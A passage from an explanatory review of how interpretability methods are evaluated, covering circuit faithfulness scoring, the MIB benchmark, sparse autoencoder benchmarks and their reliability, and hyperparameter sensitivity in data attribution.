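Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, so large errors in both directions could average out to a score near 100%.

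These results mostly concern the score of one circuit rather than a ranking of several. But Miller and colleagues also show that the choice can change which circuit is correct. They examined a tiny model that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The correct circuit needs this edge if the activation is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information, but not if it is resampled, which leaves the information intact. When they used resampling both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search algorithms they tested found it perfectly.

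### A common benchmark for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fix many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. They use the same corrupted prompts for everyone, include random circuits as controls, and define faithfulness as:

f = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

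They also separate two goals that researchers often confuse. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and a high CPR means the circuits help the model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and a low CMD means the circuits behave like the full model. If one circuit has f = 1.4 and another of the same size has f = 0.9, the first performs better, but the second is closer to the model.

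Evaluating circuits of many sizes avoids depending on a single cut-off. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness values from 0.07 to 3.48 for different circuits and models. As the cut-off fell and circuits gained components, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

Holding the test constant does not make it neutral. Mueller and colleagues ran one search method, edge attribution patching, with three kinds of replacement activation. The table shows the results on the "John and Mary" task. The last column gives scores for a model they trained to contain a known circuit, with 0.5 being chance level and 1 being perfect.

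| Activations used in the search | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the corrupted prompt | **0.03** | **0.15** | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | **0.78** |
| Optimised to do little harm | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Activations from the corrupted prompt give the best CMD but the worst recovery of the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected the good CMD, because the evaluation uses the same kind of replacement. Image tests show the same matching advantage. The gaps in the last column are small and come from one artificial model, so they are not strong evidence that averages are better. But they are a good reason to repeat the CMD evaluation with a second kind of replacement before choosing a search method.

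### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to break down a language model's activations into recognisable concepts. It rewrites each long list of activations as a combination of a few units, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs the activations with a given number of active latents. One measure of accuracy is:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

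H is the model's error in predicting the next token. If the error is 2 normally, 10 when the activations are set to zero, and 2.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them, the SAE recovers (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 95% of the loss.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether this usual score predicts anything else. They trained over 200 SAEs with seven designs and combined eight metrics:

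- Concept detection: sparse probing, which tries to recognise a concept from a few latents, and absorption, which looks for latents that miss some cases of their concept.
- Interpretability: whether another language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it is active.
- Reconstruction: loss recovered.
- Disentanglement: four tests of whether changing the latents for one concept leaves others alone. They are unlearning, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

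Reconstruction, the usual score, was a poor guide to the other results. The Matryoshka design, which learns concepts at several levels of detail, ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction with fewer than 100 active latents, but it performed best on five of the eight metrics in the typical range of 40 to 200 active latents. Karvonen and colleagues reject a single combined score because its weights would be arbitrary.

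The metrics provide limited evidence about practical tasks. Sparse probing and absorption are mainly diagnostic. The unlearning test, which measures the removal of dangerous biological knowledge, is closer to a real use, but the main model, Gemma-2-2B, performed well enough for the test to be meaningful on only one question set. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also disappeared on the smaller Pythia-160M. In a separate comparison, Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better than the model's ordinary neurons for locating particular concepts.

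A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on some of the metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from known features, so he could measure how well each SAE recovered those features. SCR and TPP both require the evaluator to choose how many latents to switch off. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the SAEs' true quality.

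| Metric | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | **0.65** | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | **0.60** |

With 500 latents, SCR tends to rank better SAEs lower. Even with 10 latents, it scored an SAE with exactly the right features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP shows the opposite pattern on artificial data, but on a real language model its score with 500 latents fell during SAE training, which makes that setting hard to trust too. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics.

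This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which it did best. The other three still support the conclusion that reconstruction is not enough. Sparse probing passed Chanin's tests more convincingly, especially a version with 113 datasets instead of five.

Small differences between SAEs are harder to measure. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the average Spearman correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44, but it fell to 0.08 for four variants of Matryoshka. On several metrics, including SCR with 10 latents, a different variant scored best with each of three training seeds. An evaluator who trained each variant once could easily conclude that one design was better when the difference came from the seed.

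### Data attribution

Data attribution traces a model's output to its training examples instead of to parts of the prompt. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on three combinations of data and model: handwritten digits with a small network, photographs with ResNet-9, and Wikipedia text with GPT-2.

They used the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The evaluator retrains the model on random subsets of the training data and records each retrained model's output on the same test example. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its attributions for the examples in that subset. LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, so higher is better.

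One common method, the influence function, estimates how a training example affected the output:

attribution = −gᵀ(H + cI)⁻¹gᵢ

Here g is the gradient of the test output, gᵢ is the gradient of the training example's loss, H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. The regularisation value c keeps the formula from dividing by numbers close to zero. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.0001, the formula multiplies by 5,000 when c is 0.0001, but by only 99 when c is 0.01. A small c can therefore let a few flat directions dominate the result. Raising c from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of the influence function.

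The best settings also differed between datasets and models. Using the model from after five rounds of training worked best for the digits but poorly for the photographs. Settings interacted too. TRAK, which compresses the gradients before using them, did badly with 8,192 dimensions and little regularisation, but with enough regularisation, more dimensions gave a better score.

These are settings of the attribution method, whereas the reversals in token attribution came from settings of the test. The results therefore show that a method can lose a comparison because its user tuned it badly, but they provide little evidence about how sensitive LDS itself is. Every score used 50 retrained models, so a correlation near zero for one test example has a standard error of about 0.14. Adding test examples would not remove all of this uncertainty, because they would share the same 50 models. Retraining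 on new subsets would show whether the ranking of methods is stable, but the compute this requires is also why few users can tune these methods properly. GPT-2 was the only language model in the study, so the evidence for larger ones is especially limited.
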